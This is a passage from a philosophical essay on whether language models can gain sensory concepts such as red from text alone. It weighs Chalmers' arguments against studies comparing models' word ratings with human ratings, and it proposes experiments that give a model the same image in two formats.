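Chalmers also compares a text-only version of GPT-4 with one that could process images. Their scores on standardized tests, such as law school exams, were usually equal or very close. He thinks the small advantages of the version with images may come from information found only in the pictures. In the slides for his March 2023 debate, Chalmers treats such results as some evidence against *sensism*, the view that there is no cognition without sensation.

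Law exams are a poor test of the benefits of sight, because learning to see would not teach a model contract law. Questions about how objects fit together or what happens when something falls would be a better test, even if they were entirely in words.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was ever trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues put their questions about the number of colors to a June 2023 version, which they say was trained only on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used GPT-4 at about the same time but say that, according to the available information, OpenAI had trained it on text and images. A model that accepts only text from users may still have been trained on images.

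GPT-4's answers to questions from Hauptman and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. If the model had learned from images, this correlation would not show what text alone can teach. GPT-4's explanations don't show this either. It justified its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", as a person would, though a text-only model would never have seen one.

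The doubt also affects the exam results. If OpenAI trained both versions on images, comparing them would show only how much it helps to look at pictures during an exam.

### Smelling flowers and lifting boxes

Xu and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They compared four models' ratings of thousands of English words with ratings people had given the same words. Some questions were about qualities that don't directly involve a sense, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is. Others asked how much one experiences it through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For the senses and actions, the comparison covered 4,442 words.

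The models at first responded that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much *human beings* experience each thing. A high score would show that a model has knowledge of how people experience flowers, not that it experiences flowers itself.

To judge the scores, Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people, and people with one another. This table gives the number of qualities for which they found no good evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves:

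| Model | Training, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensory qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level on the senses or on actions, but they may still have known something about them. Two people who have both smelled roses agree closely about how much one experiences a rose by smelling it, and a model can fall short of that agreement and still be right about most flowers.

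Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did especially badly on actions. One is that people may seldom describe their movements in words. For example, when we write about lifting a box, we rarely mention what our back is doing. The other is that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

Hubert Dreyfus and Alison Adam made a related criticism of AI long before language models existed, stressing the practical knowledge that comes from having a body. Chalmers replies that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to control a body, with only brief further training. The two findings are compatible, because a model could have learned much of what is useful for movement without being able to say which muscles people use. But the further training provides new information, so the ease of adaptation doesn't show that the model already had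 practical knowledge.

### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did. Xu and colleagues found that it improved most on qualities that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and for about 26 percent in the comparison between Gemini and PaLM.

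This suggests that learning from images helped. But OpenAI's and Google's image-trained models also differed from their text-only models in other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' secrecy makes it hard to isolate the effect of images.

Their figures for taste are another reason for caution about how much images helped GPT-4. In people's ratings, taste barely correlates with vision. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people about taste almost as much as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 agreed with them far less. Pictures of food might have taught GPT-4 something about taste, but more text or better training could also explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues report that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4. If DeepSeek-V3 learned only from text, images may have contributed less to GPT-4's success than its improvement over GPT-3.5 suggests.

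How closely models match people may also depend on how researchers ask the question. *The Grounding Gap* reports two experiments in which 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. People doing this task mention feelings, social situations and things they can perceive. The researchers found a large and consistent gap between the models and people. The paper also cites work in which models could approximate people's *ratings* of words for emotional and sensory qualities.

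The researchers also looked inside Google's Gemma models with *sparse autoencoders*, which separate a network's activity into many simpler features. They found features related to the senses, inner states and social life. So a model may contain information about how people experience an abstract concept without including it in its answers. Because some of the 21 models may have learned from images, we can't attribute the difference in their answers to a lack of sensory input.

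Images probably help more with concrete words than with abstract ones. Trott describes a 2018 study in which a model used information from a large collection of text and from Google images to predict which words people would consider similar. The model did best when it relied mostly on images for concrete words and mostly on text for abstract ones.

A text-trained model also needs far more language than a person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. So even if the text contains everything one could learn by looking at flowers, looking is a much faster way to learn it.

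### The same information in two formats

Chalmers goes further. He expects a text-only model to do as well as a multimodal model on tasks set in words if it has the same information, with every training image spelled out in words. This assumes that both models are powerful enough and similar in size and design. His reason is that a powerful model could easily translate one format into the other.

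A digital photograph is a grid of dots, and three numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue in each dot. We can put the same numbers in a sentence, such as "The top left dot has red 255, green 0 and blue 0." With one sentence for each dot, we could describe the whole photograph without losing anything.

But the descriptions would be extremely long. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so a million photographs contain three trillion. That is comparable to the amount of text developers use to train a large model. Ordinary captions are much shorter because they leave nearly everything out.

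None of the comparisons above holds information constant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides images. If the two versions of GPT-4 were trained differently, the one with images had extra information. If they were trained the same way, comparing them doesn't test what learning from images adds. Sighted people also have information that blind people lack. The small difference on exams fits Chalmers' prediction but doesn't test it.

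Researchers could test this by training two networks of the same size and design on the same ordinary text, then giving one a set of images in the usual format and the other the same images as written lists of numbers. They would then ask both networks questions in words, including questions about shapes and movements. If the network with ordinary images did better, the extra information in the images could not be the reason, because both networks received it.

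A limited learner might well do better with one format than another. The numerals XLVII and 47 stand for the same number, but most of us would find it much easier to multiply 47 by 28 than XLVII by XXVIII. Similarly, a network that receives an image as a grid may have direct access to which dots are next to each other, while one that receives a list has to compute this.

Chalmers can answer that a powerful enough model would overcome this difficulty, just as an ideal mathematician could calculate with Roman numerals. That is plausible but hard to test, because whenever a multimodal model did better, one could say that the text-only model wasn't powerful enough. The claim also leaves open which format is better for models that developers can build.

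Even if Chalmers is right, the text-only model still depends on the senses indirectly. Someone or something had to record the images, and the model receives the results in another form. Its success would therefore not show that a system could learn the same things without any information from the senses.

### Why should a picture give a model the concept of red?

Inside a computer, text and images are both sequences of binary numbers, and a model may process them in much the same way. Yet it seems natural to think that a model given a picture of a tomato could have a sensory concept of red, while a model given the picture's numbers as text could not. It is hard to see how such a small difference in format could matter so much, and Chalmers leaves this puzzle open.

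The same puzzle doesn't arise for people, because they process sights and sentences very differently. If someone read the numbers aloud to Mary in her black-and-white room, she would hear or remember a long list, but nothing would look red to her.

Chalmers lists three possible answers. One is that neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts. This removes the puzzle, but it means adding a camera to a language model would not give it a sensory concept of red. Defenders of grounding who hope multimodal models will provide it would have to explain what else those models need.

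Chalmers tentatively prefers another answer, that both kinds of model can have them as long as the text-only model receives a suitable translation of the image. He suggests that a model which handles such translations well enough may in a way be *sensing*, and that language models may blur the borders between sensing, thinking and understanding. This fits his account of pure thinkers, because a model that senses through text does not lack senses. But an ordinary sentence about tomatoes is not a translation of an image, so his answer gives no reason to think that models acquire a full concept of red from ordinary books.

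The remaining answer is that only the multimodal model has them, because it uses text and images for different purposes. For instance, it might use images to track where things are and text mainly to make and understand statements. This would explain why the format matters in some models. But if a text-only model learned to use the lists of numbers exactly as the multimodal model uses images, the explanation would no longer apply.

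Researchers could investigate these roles by giving a model the same tomato as an image and as a list, comparing the internal states that result, and changing one of those states to see whether the model's answers change in the same way. If the two formats led to the same states with the same effects, it would be hard to argue that only the image gives the model a sensory concept. But researchers still would not know whether both formats give it one or neither does.

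The answer may also differ for representations, experiences and concepts. A model could represent a tomato's color in a format suited to images but not experience it, just as a digital camera records colors without, as far as we know, seeing anything. If a full concept of red requires experiencing red, as Mary's case suggests to many philosophers, comparing how a model processes two kinds of file will not show whether it has the concept.
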